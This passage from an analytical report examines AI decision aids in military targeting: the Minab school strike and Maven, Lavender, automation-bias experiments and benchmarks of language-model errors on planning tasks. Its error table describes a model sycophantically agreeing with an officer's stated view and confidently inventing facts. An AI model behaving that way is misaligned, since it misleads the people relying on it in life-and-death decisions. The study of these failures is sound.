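The two most detailed accounts differ on the software's role. Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. The reporters could not establish why. On this account, staff took the lack of a warning to mean the data was sound, although the software may never have checked it.

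Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one tool and the staff who later used Maven never saw them. But they call for different remedies, because missing warnings are a software problem, while ignored warnings suggest that people had too little time or too little reason to stop.

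Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence on a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that Maven had no such check in February, or only a weaker one.

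No published account reports that Claude was used in the decision to strike the school. CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon refused to answer publicly while the investigation was under way.

The military classified the site as an IRGC facility years before Claude reached classified networks in late 2024, so Claude can't have made the original error. It could have repeated the error in a ranking or in a summary that left out the age of the data. The officials told Bloomberg that the site "emerged" as a recommended target after staff entered it into Maven, but the account doesn't identify which part of the software recommended it, or whether a person did.

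It is also uncertain whether a language model could have caught the mistake. The 2019 note was in a tool not linked to the target database, so a model reading that database would not have found it. Checking against a public map might have worked better. Some targeting experts now propose automating this check and having a person review any mismatch.

The press has tended to blame either AI or people. NDTV's retelling of the Bloomberg report focuses on over-reliance on AI, although Bloomberg's sources described an accumulation of smaller failures. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people, also citing unnamed sources. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the school strike with earlier US strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015, killing at least 42 people, and a misidentified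 group in 2021, killing ten civilians. Both happened before the military had frontier language models, so such errors can occur without one.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. His account fits the evidence on Minab better than either headline does. People created the bad record and left it uncorrected for years, and Maven then helped them add it to a strike list in minutes.

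The Pentagon's conclusions could settle some of this. Investigators submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years, according to CNN's account in Egypt Independent. Bloomberg later reported that top officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). In September, the UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". That finding concerns the duty to verify and would stand whether or not a model had been involved.

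### The raid that captured Maduro

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal and other outlets first reported that the US military had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, in Caracas on 3 January. Some accounts date the raid itself to February, probably because these reports appeared then. Officials have confirmed the raid, but the reports of Claude's use rely on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to say whether the military had used its model in any particular operation.

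Forecast International mentions reports that Claude was used both before and during the mission. Even if this is right, "during" could cover very different jobs. A model could have translated intercepted messages while the aircraft were in the air, or summarised news coverage for officials in Washington. The reports don't establish what the model did, so the raid shows at most that the military was willing to have a frontier model available in a live operation, not that the model influenced a decision to use force.

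### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems are often discussed alongside frontier language models, but neither is known to be one. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on features they shared with known militants.

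Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that target production in Gaza had gone from about 50 a year to 100 a day once the military activated Gospel in the 2021 war. As with Maven, the figure measures how many targets were produced, not how many were correct.

Reports of very short reviews are mainly about Lavender. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, often checking only that the person was a man. The officers also said an internal check of several hundred cases had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that sample was representative, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes.

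The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In 2023, before the war, an Israeli colonel told Bloomberg that people took a few more minutes to review the output of Fire Factory, a related tool for planning strikes.

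These accounts conflict less than they seem to about how long officers spend on review. A rule requiring an independent examination does not determine how long it takes, and the colonel was speaking before the war about a planning tool, not about Lavender's use during the war. The accounts do conflict about what Lavender is, and outsiders can't resolve this without seeing the software. The 20-second figure comes from a small group of officers and may not hold for other units or later months. The military has not published review times that would refute it.

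Commercial models have also played some part in Israel's war. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft and used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which staff could then compare with the military's own targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. This use resembles Claude's reported work more closely than Lavender does, because the model processes language early in the process and other software handles the targets.

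Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from units, so that commanders can see where both sides' forces are. Computer vision helps find vehicles in the video. Delta as a whole is not known to be a frontier language model. Its main benefit is probably that soldiers in different places can see the same information.

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). He was talking about drones, not Delta, but any system that searches video has to deal with the same camouflage.

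### Errors, refusals and review times

The public record contains no combat error rate for Claude or for Maven as a whole. Livingstone compares a pre-war figure of about 60 percent for Maven's object recognition with 84 percent for human analysts, but the Maven figure doesn't measure how often the full process, including human review, sent a weapon to the wrong place.

Nobody can calculate the error rate from the strikes themselves, either. CENTCOM reported striking 13,000 targets, one of which is known to have been a school, but the error rate would be one in 13,000 only if every other strike was correct. The Minab strike became known because it killed so many children and left a building that satellites could photograph. A strike on an empty warehouse or a decoy might never be identified as an error. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries that don't assess the effects of operations involving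 AI can't say whether their tools are making things better or worse.

Rejected recommendations are just as important, but no public source gives a number for them. Suppose operators accepted 98 of every 100 targets that Maven proposed. The proposals could have been very good, or the operators could have hardly looked at them. To tell which, investigators would need to know which proposals the operators rejected and why, and whether they also rejected targets that another team had judged sound.

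The time spent on each review is also unreported. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an exceedingly small amount of time to check intelligence, but he gave no measurement. The "several minutes" in the Bloomberg account refers to preparing lists, and some of the people who worked on those lists at later stages may have spent much longer. The time per review can't be calculated from a daily total, because analysts may have studied one target for months and another for less than a minute.

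Maven's logs may contain some of these figures, and the Minab report could reveal them for at least one target. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position was that it was still going on. If so, the 30 days would not yet have begun.

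## Do operators check the advice when time is short?

No review times or rejection counts are available from the Iran war, so the evidence on whether operators check advice comes from experiments and older accidents. It concerns two opposite mistakes. Automation bias, which gets most of the attention, is trusting automated advice too much. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. One operator can make both in a single shift, by accepting a false target from a tool that has been right all morning and then ignoring a sound warning from a tool that was wrong yesterday.

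### Why people check good advice less

Automation bias leads to errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the system gave no alert). In the port example, striking the decoy at site B is an error of commission. Overlooking a launcher because the software drew no box around it is an error of omission. If Bloomberg's sources are right that staff at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag old information, the Minab strike involved an omission too. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

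Psychologists attribute much of this to limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people rely on automated advice, and adopt it without verifying it, because of how they divide limited attention between tasks. An operator with three screens looks at whichever seems most worth checking. If a tool is right 99 times in 100, someone who checks every answer will find an average of one mistake per hundred checks, and the other 99 will feel like wasted time.

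A more accurate tool can get less scrutiny. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This can cancel out an improvement in the tool. Suppose one tool gives ten wrong answers in every hundred, and a wary operator catches eight of them. A better tool gives only two wrong answers, but the operator has stopped checking and catches neither, so two mistakes get through with either tool.

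Relying on the better tool without checking is still reasonable for many jobs, since it saves time without reducing accuracy, but much less so when a mistake can mean that a missile hits a school.

Language models may make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible than a bare output from older software. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it rather than measuring it on military staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those the model suggested. It also cautions that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A rate from one experiment may therefore not hold in a targeting cell.

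### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues saw reasons why officers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians. Officers are under pressure to decide quickly, many have little technical training in AI, and knowing their own limits on a fast battlefield may lead them to rely too heavily on machines. But military education might teach them to use such tools carefully. The researchers tested both possibilities on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

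In May 2025, 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course were contacted, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times, with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder. In these rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and some of its features were partly or fully hidden.

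After most answers, an adviser gave a recommendation. The experimenters presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Participants then saw a reminder of their answer and could keep or change it. In a control condition, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

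The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of who gave it or how well tested the adviser was said to be. Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because a hidden feature in the harder rounds made it impossible to check the advice by eye.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
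| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following advice, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Both groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less of this aversion, and they count the result against their prediction.

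### What the percentages count

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The totals behind them, 516 and 1,592, closely match the number of easier rounds that came with any AI advice, right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these should have carried AI advice, which gives roughly 524. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds counted, so in those rounds there was no wrong advice to follow.

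The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they use only trials with wrong advice, 870 in all across both groups. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8 percent, and dividing the public's 143 errors by half of 1,592 gives 18.0 percent, so the statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it changed little. The cadets' rate is uncertain because they made so few errors. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

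These rates probably understate how often wrong advice changed a correct answer, because they include cases where the participant had already misidentified the aircraft and the advice agreed, so there was nothing to switch. During practice, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their timed answers were about as accurate, cadets who had the correct answer switched to the wrong advice roughly one time in ten, and the public about one time in three. The estimate is crude because time pressure and hidden features could change accuracy a good deal.

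The public's practice score of 52 percent also complicates the comparison, because guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 percent. Someone who is guessing isn't obviously relying too much on a supposedly well-tested algorithm by accepting its advice. Some of the gap between the groups could come from the cadets being better at recognising the aircraft. The adjustment for practice scores partly addresses this, but untimed practice is an imperfect measure of skill under time pressure.

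The evidence for aversion is much weaker. The advice was correct in roughly half the trials, or about 258, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, nearly nine in ten. Most of them had presumably been right already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. They still conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but the counts don't support that. Measuring aversion would require looking only at people who were wrong at first and then received correct advice.

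Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or algorithm, was described as well tested. The description made no clear difference to young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability, which is useful when testing predicts accuracy. In this experiment, however, the advice was random under both descriptions. An exaggerated claim of testing might therefore mislead a cadet more than it would a civilian.

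### How far the result reaches

These results come from cadets and may not hold for serving officers, especially tired ones in wartime. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The 236 cadets also volunteered for the survey, which came from their own academy in a year with the official theme "The Human and the Machine". Some may have guessed what the survey was about and taken more care than usual.

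The three years between the two surveys also matter, because public experience with AI grew a lot after 2022. Kahn and colleagues accept that this explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background, but they argue that the aircraft task hasn't changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. They are right about the task, but their claim about the average person is hard to confirm without surveying young civilians again.

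The study did not use a language model, although Defense One describes the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". Participants received a one-word identification and a sentence about the adviser's testing. An operator who reads a model's summary gets several paragraphs of reasons and has to open the underlying reports to check them. The researchers left out the harder rounds, which most resemble the situation of a hurried staff officer who receives a summary but can't verify it in time.

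The experiment also encouraged independent judgement because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and then saw that answer again. In Maven, the box or the ranked list usually comes first, so the operator may never form a separate opinion to compare it with. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, so participants could not become complacent after a long run of good advice.

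Finally, the design could not detect errors of omission, because participants always received a recommendation before they had a chance to correct anything. Cadets may be just as likely as anyone else to assume nothing is wrong when the system shows no alert.

### Does knowing about AI help?

The wider study behind the public sample, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people too ready to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers on AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with a peak of 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top.

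Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too readily, and those who know a lot are more selective. Over-reliance peaks near the average level of AI knowledge. An organisation that gives everybody a brief introduction to AI could therefore push its most sceptical members towards over-reliance.

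The curve measures how often people changed their minds, including when they were right to switch because the advice was correct. The results for people who had done poorly in practice are a better sign of good judgement. When advice pulled them towards or away from a correct answer, those with little background in AI ended up right only about half the time, compared with almost 70 percent of the time for those with a lot. But few people scored near the top of the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants got both knowledge questions fully right, so the right-hand end of the curve is based on little data.

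Participants' confidence in their own skill also affected how often they followed the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers to follow its advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. The perfect scorers also paid more attention to how well tested the AI was said to be, switching about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 percent for one still in testing.

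The West Point results fit this picture only partly. Cadets knew more about AI than the public and made fewer errors, but in the adjusted comparison, being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while their background in AI did not. The cadets' advantage could come from military training in general, the kind of person West Point admits, motivation or something else the survey did not measure. Kahn and colleagues say they can't establish the cause. Horowitz's comment to Defense One that such training "could be effective" is therefore a reasonable hope, but no trial of a particular course supports it.

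### What officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed older and more senior officers about trust, though none of them had to act on their answers. The officers were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, and most were between 36 and 55. In a conjoint experiment, they rated a series of made-up cases whose features varied at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

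Every case involved US Army forces adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an equal opponent. The cases differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, and the number of civilians killed. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether an ally or an adversary had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. Average trust was somewhat positive for most kinds of system.

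Lushenko concludes that officers don't simply defer to machines, and their written comments support him. One officer wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. But the survey measured attitudes, and Lushenko notes that it does not reproduce the stress of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. An officer can set a high standard in a survey and still approve a list without opening the files. Early scepticism did not protect the artillery targeter in Manson's account, either.

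The preference for human control could even weaken checking. If officers trust a system more because a person reviews its output, each may rely on someone else to review it. Lushenko did not test this, and neither did the aircraft experiments, in which everyone worked alone.

### What the clock itself does

None of these studies isolates the effect of a deadline. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers in response to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft participants could see, so the time limit may explain all, some or none of the increase. The limit of 10 or 7 seconds applied to identifying the aircraft, and neither paper states a limit for the final answer, so participants may have had unlimited time to consider the advice.

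*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their estimate 67 times to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The wrong changes made up about 7 percent of all the assessments with AI advice, and this automation-bias rate was much the same with time pressure as without. But the experts' estimates were further from the truth under pressure.

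This is weak evidence that haste leaves the error rate unchanged. With only 38 errors split between the two conditions, a sizeable difference could easily go undetected, and the analysis relied on descriptive statistics because some of the data had been lost to filtering. The finding about severity is still worth taking seriously. Hurried targeteers might accept no more wrong recommendations than unhurried ones but do more harm with each, for example by not noticing that a questionable site is next to a clinic.

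No published experiment appears to have timed serving operators while they checked a language model's advice on a military task. The Air Force's trials reported how long it took to produce plans, but not how long it took to find the bad ones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. The same caution applies to reassuring results, because a label identifying an aircraft and a page of reasoned prose both count as "AI advice" but take very different amounts of work to check.

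### Patriot and Vincennes

Well-known accidents seem to illustrate both too much trust in a system and too little. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. People often say these crews trusted their system too much. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's sensors had collected accurate data, and people often say its crew trusted their system too little.

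The Patriot case fits this pattern reasonably well. Horowitz and Kahn trace the two accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that should tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An automated decision aid made an error, and the units' established practice was to go with the automated settings. That practice shifts some of the responsibility away from the crews, because an operator who follows it may not be showing any personal bias. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault.

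The crew of the Vincennes had to identify the aircraft themselves because the ship's Aegis combat system could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his review of the Navy's findings that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

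The crew of the Vincennes had correct data but misread it. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military shared with civilian airlines. Shortly after take-off, a member of the crew detected an identification signal that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced the aircraft as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had left the equipment's range setting on the airfield, so the equipment may have picked up a different aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

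Captain Will Rogers received correct range and altitude information until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, and three others believed the same. But it was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the ship fired, killing all 290 people on board. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's repeated warnings.

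The crew made two different mistakes in a few minutes. They accepted a false indication from their identification equipment, which looks like automation bias, and then misread a correct altitude. The second error doesn't really fit the term algorithm aversion, since there is no sign that anyone distrusted the display. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, said stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once the crew believed they were facing a fighter, they seem to have read the numbers to fit that belief.

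The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that either error decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have assumed the unidentified aircraft was hostile, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought it was impossible to double-check every piece of data in battle, but he wanted the Navy to consider showing directly on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also planned changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

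A language model in that control room might have pointed out that the aircraft was climbing if it had compared successive altitude readings. But a summary based on the crew's own reports would have described a descending F-14 in clear and confident prose, which could have made things worse.

### How much time does each target get?

The published target counts limit the average time available for review. The table assumes that each target gets one review and that everyone works for the full 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. The higher count is the number of targets that GZERO Media says Maven could process per day with language models.

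| Targets in 24 hours | One reviewer, in sequence | 20 reviewers, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds each | About 29 minutes each |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds each | Under 6 minutes each |

Real staff work in shifts. If the 20 people split the day into two shifts of ten, the average falls to about 14 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and just under 3 minutes at 5,000. If two people must review every target independently, each has half that time.

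Such averages depend on the number of reviewers, which is not public for the Iran war, so they can make a campaign look either reckless or careful. They also exclude time spent on earlier work. A final review of 86 seconds might follow many hours of study for a planned target, but none for one that appeared that morning. Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly, spending a few seconds on a known radar site in the desert and an hour on a building in a town.

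The 5,000 is a capacity, not a count of strikes, so neither 17 seconds nor 6 minutes measures how anyone reviewed a real target.

More time doesn't guarantee a better check. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its record. A reviewer may learn nothing from rereading an outdated file for 29 minutes, but could find the school on a current map in less than 86 seconds. The value of a check depends on whether the reviewer looks at something independent of the recommendation and is free to reject the recommendation.

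A similar dispute surrounds Israel's Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, operators who took longer under the same rules might have approved many of the same targets. But this argument is about what caused the errors and doesn't establish how long the reviews took.

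Tempo is much stronger evidence when we know how long a proper check takes. Suppose one person needs 30 minutes to vet a target fully. Twenty people working around the clock could then vet 960 targets a day. They would almost keep up with 1,000 targets a day, but at 5,000, about four in five would have to go through with a shorter check, with no check, or based on work done before the campaign began.

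## How reliable are the outputs on military tasks?

When operators have less time to check a model's advice, the harm depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether they could spot the mistake in a hurry. On planning tasks, current models still make many mistakes, mainly omissions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models the kind of document pack a planning staff receives, and the best model got 62 percent of an expert checklist right.

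Omission is one of six kinds of error that matter to an operator. The table shows what each could look like in the port example. The last column is inferred from how the errors arise, not measured.

| Error | In the port example | Could an operator notice it in a minute? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The model gives a range for a launcher that no file describes | Yes, if the answer links to a source and the operator opens it |
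| Old data presented as current | "Site C is an ammunition store", from a nine-year-old record | Yes, if the screen shows the record's date |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the report of decoys around site B | No, because the operator would have to read the original reports |
| Unstable answer | One officer gets B first, and another who words the question differently gets E | Only by asking again in other words |
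| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view) | An officer writes "B looks like the main threat", and the model finds reasons to agree | Only by asking again without giving an opinion |
| Misplaced confidence | The model writes "almost certainly a launcher" when such detections are right one time in six | No, because it takes a record of many past answers |

### Invented facts and old facts

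A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so when it lacks a fact, it can make up a plausible answer that reads just like a correct one. For example, a model with no data on a rare launcher might give the range of a more common one.

Errors about doctrine can be just as plausible. *SALUTE* (2026), a test of defence knowledge, includes a question about why a unit might delay setting up survey control points (precisely measured reference positions) while GPS is working. Two small general-purpose models chose an answer that sounded right but was too general, while a model adapted to military material chose correctly. A specialist would probably spot the mistake, but a tired officer from another branch might not. This single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

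The usual remedy is retrieval, the kind of document search that chose the ten records in the port example. If the answer includes page numbers, an operator can check a figure in less than a minute, though the page itself may be out of date. Without retrieval, the model has only its training data to draw on, so it may describe a unit's position as it was a year ago.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe one safeguard against outdated data. Their software keeps search results for up to an hour to save time, but deletes them as soon as somebody uploads a new manual or edits a document. This works for manuals because somebody issues each new edition. At Minab, nobody updated the record when the site became a school, so a fresh search would have returned the same wrong entry.

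### The Brazilian Air Force pilot

Dantas and colleagues built their system for analysts whose computers can't connect to outside networks. They compared it with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts on ten multiple-choice questions about radio waves and antennas. The questions covered basic material from a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets, and the analysts could consult the manual during the test.

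Three of the four analysts got all ten questions right and the fourth got eight, for an average of 9.5. The system also got eight, in 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The system matched only the lowest-scoring analyst, though the paper describes this as matching the human score.

The speed advantage also depends on the model answering with a single letter. When the same model had to add a justification of two to four lines, which the paper calls essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for the analyst who scored eight.

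With four people and ten questions, chance could explain many of these differences. The system accepts images, but the test covered only knowledge of the manual, not image interpretation. The models were small enough to run on a workstation with a laptop graphics card, so the scores are weak evidence about frontier models.

Analysts in the pilot also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, which suggests they could use help. None of them has yet written one with the system's assistance. That comparison is planned for the next phase and will be more informative than the quiz.

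### What a summary leaves out

Every summary leaves out some details. A model tends to keep what looks central in the text, so it may omit the detail that matters most to a decision if that detail appears only once, such as in a table on page 30.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Scale AI, tested this on mission analysis, the planning step in which staff define the problem before proposing courses of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and a total of 1,257 yes-or-no checks on what a brief should contain or avoid. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another language model graded them.

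| Type of item | Share that the models included |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread across several documents | 49% |
| Requires inference | 33% |

The models did best on limits already set in the documents, such as what the force must or must not do, and included 72 percent of these. They included only 31 percent of the items on what the commander still needed to find out. An operator may therefore get a decent description of the situation but little warning about the next decision.

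About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, and only 1.6 percent involved incorrect or unsupported content. The 1.6 percent isn't a hallucination rate, because the grading model didn't have the source documents and could easily miss fabricated content that the checklist didn't cover.

One brief by Claude Opus 5 shows how hard omissions are to spot. The source documents, which described a crisis around Cuba, named seven governments willing to help or to receive refugees. The brief cited the relevant paragraph three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". All three citations were correct, so checking them would have revealed no mistake, but a staff officer relying on the brief would not have known which governments to call.

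The word limit explains some of the omissions. The organisers cut off 27 of Opus 5's 30 briefs at 3,000 words. None of GPT-6 Astra's briefs reached the limit, but it still got only 53 percent of the checklist right. Without a limit, Astra's score rose by 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, but its briefs averaged about 7,000 words. Briefs of that length take about half an hour to read, which is too long for a summary meant to inform an urgent decision. Setting models to reason for longer made no consistent difference.

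The test has no human baseline, because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief. A hurried human staff might also miss 40 percent of the checklist. The four planners who checked the grading often disagreed about whether a brief had met an item, so the percentages are less precise than they look. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in this field because it is part of the team building Thunderforge. Even so, the general pattern is believable, because every model did worse on inferred facts than on stated ones.

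### Missing and contradictory reports

The gaps and contradictions in real intelligence seem to make models perform worse without making them more cautious. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Language models scored each plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The tested models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

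| Share of the scenario affected | Claude Opus 4.6, information missing | Claude Opus 4.6, contradictory reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.52 | Not stated in the text |

Contradictory reports harmed the models' outputs more than missing ones did. According to Li and colleagues, models tended to follow one report and ignore the conflict. When much of the information was missing, they relied on whatever simple numbers remained, such as troop counts. In the port example, a model could follow the drone report of a launcher at site B and never mention the report of decoys, even if it had received both.

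Some of the decline reflects the scoring, because the rubric awards no points for asking for more information. A model that sensibly refused to choose between two reports would also lose marks. People would probably do worse too with 40 percent of their information in dispute, but there is no human comparison. The models' failure to mention the conflict is more worrying than the lower score, because an operator who doesn't know about a conflict can't investigate it.

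### The same question in other words

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. The models, which are now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Each model answered the same prompt 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of answers to compare per model.

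The researchers used software that compares meaning as well as wording to score each pair of answers from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scale, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording gave 0.37. They treated 0.25 as the point at which two answers differed in substance, and all five models gave answers that differed this much.

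Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a word other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, a model mostly gives the same answer to the same prompt. Even at this setting, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency in the study than random sampling did. A vendor can therefore make a tool look stable in a demonstration by setting the temperature to zero and repeating one prompt, but two officers who phrase the same question differently may get different advice.

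Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much answers differed, not which were better. Differing advice isn't necessarily bad, since two good staff officers might also propose different plans. Inconsistency matters more when a question has a right answer, such as whether a site is a school.

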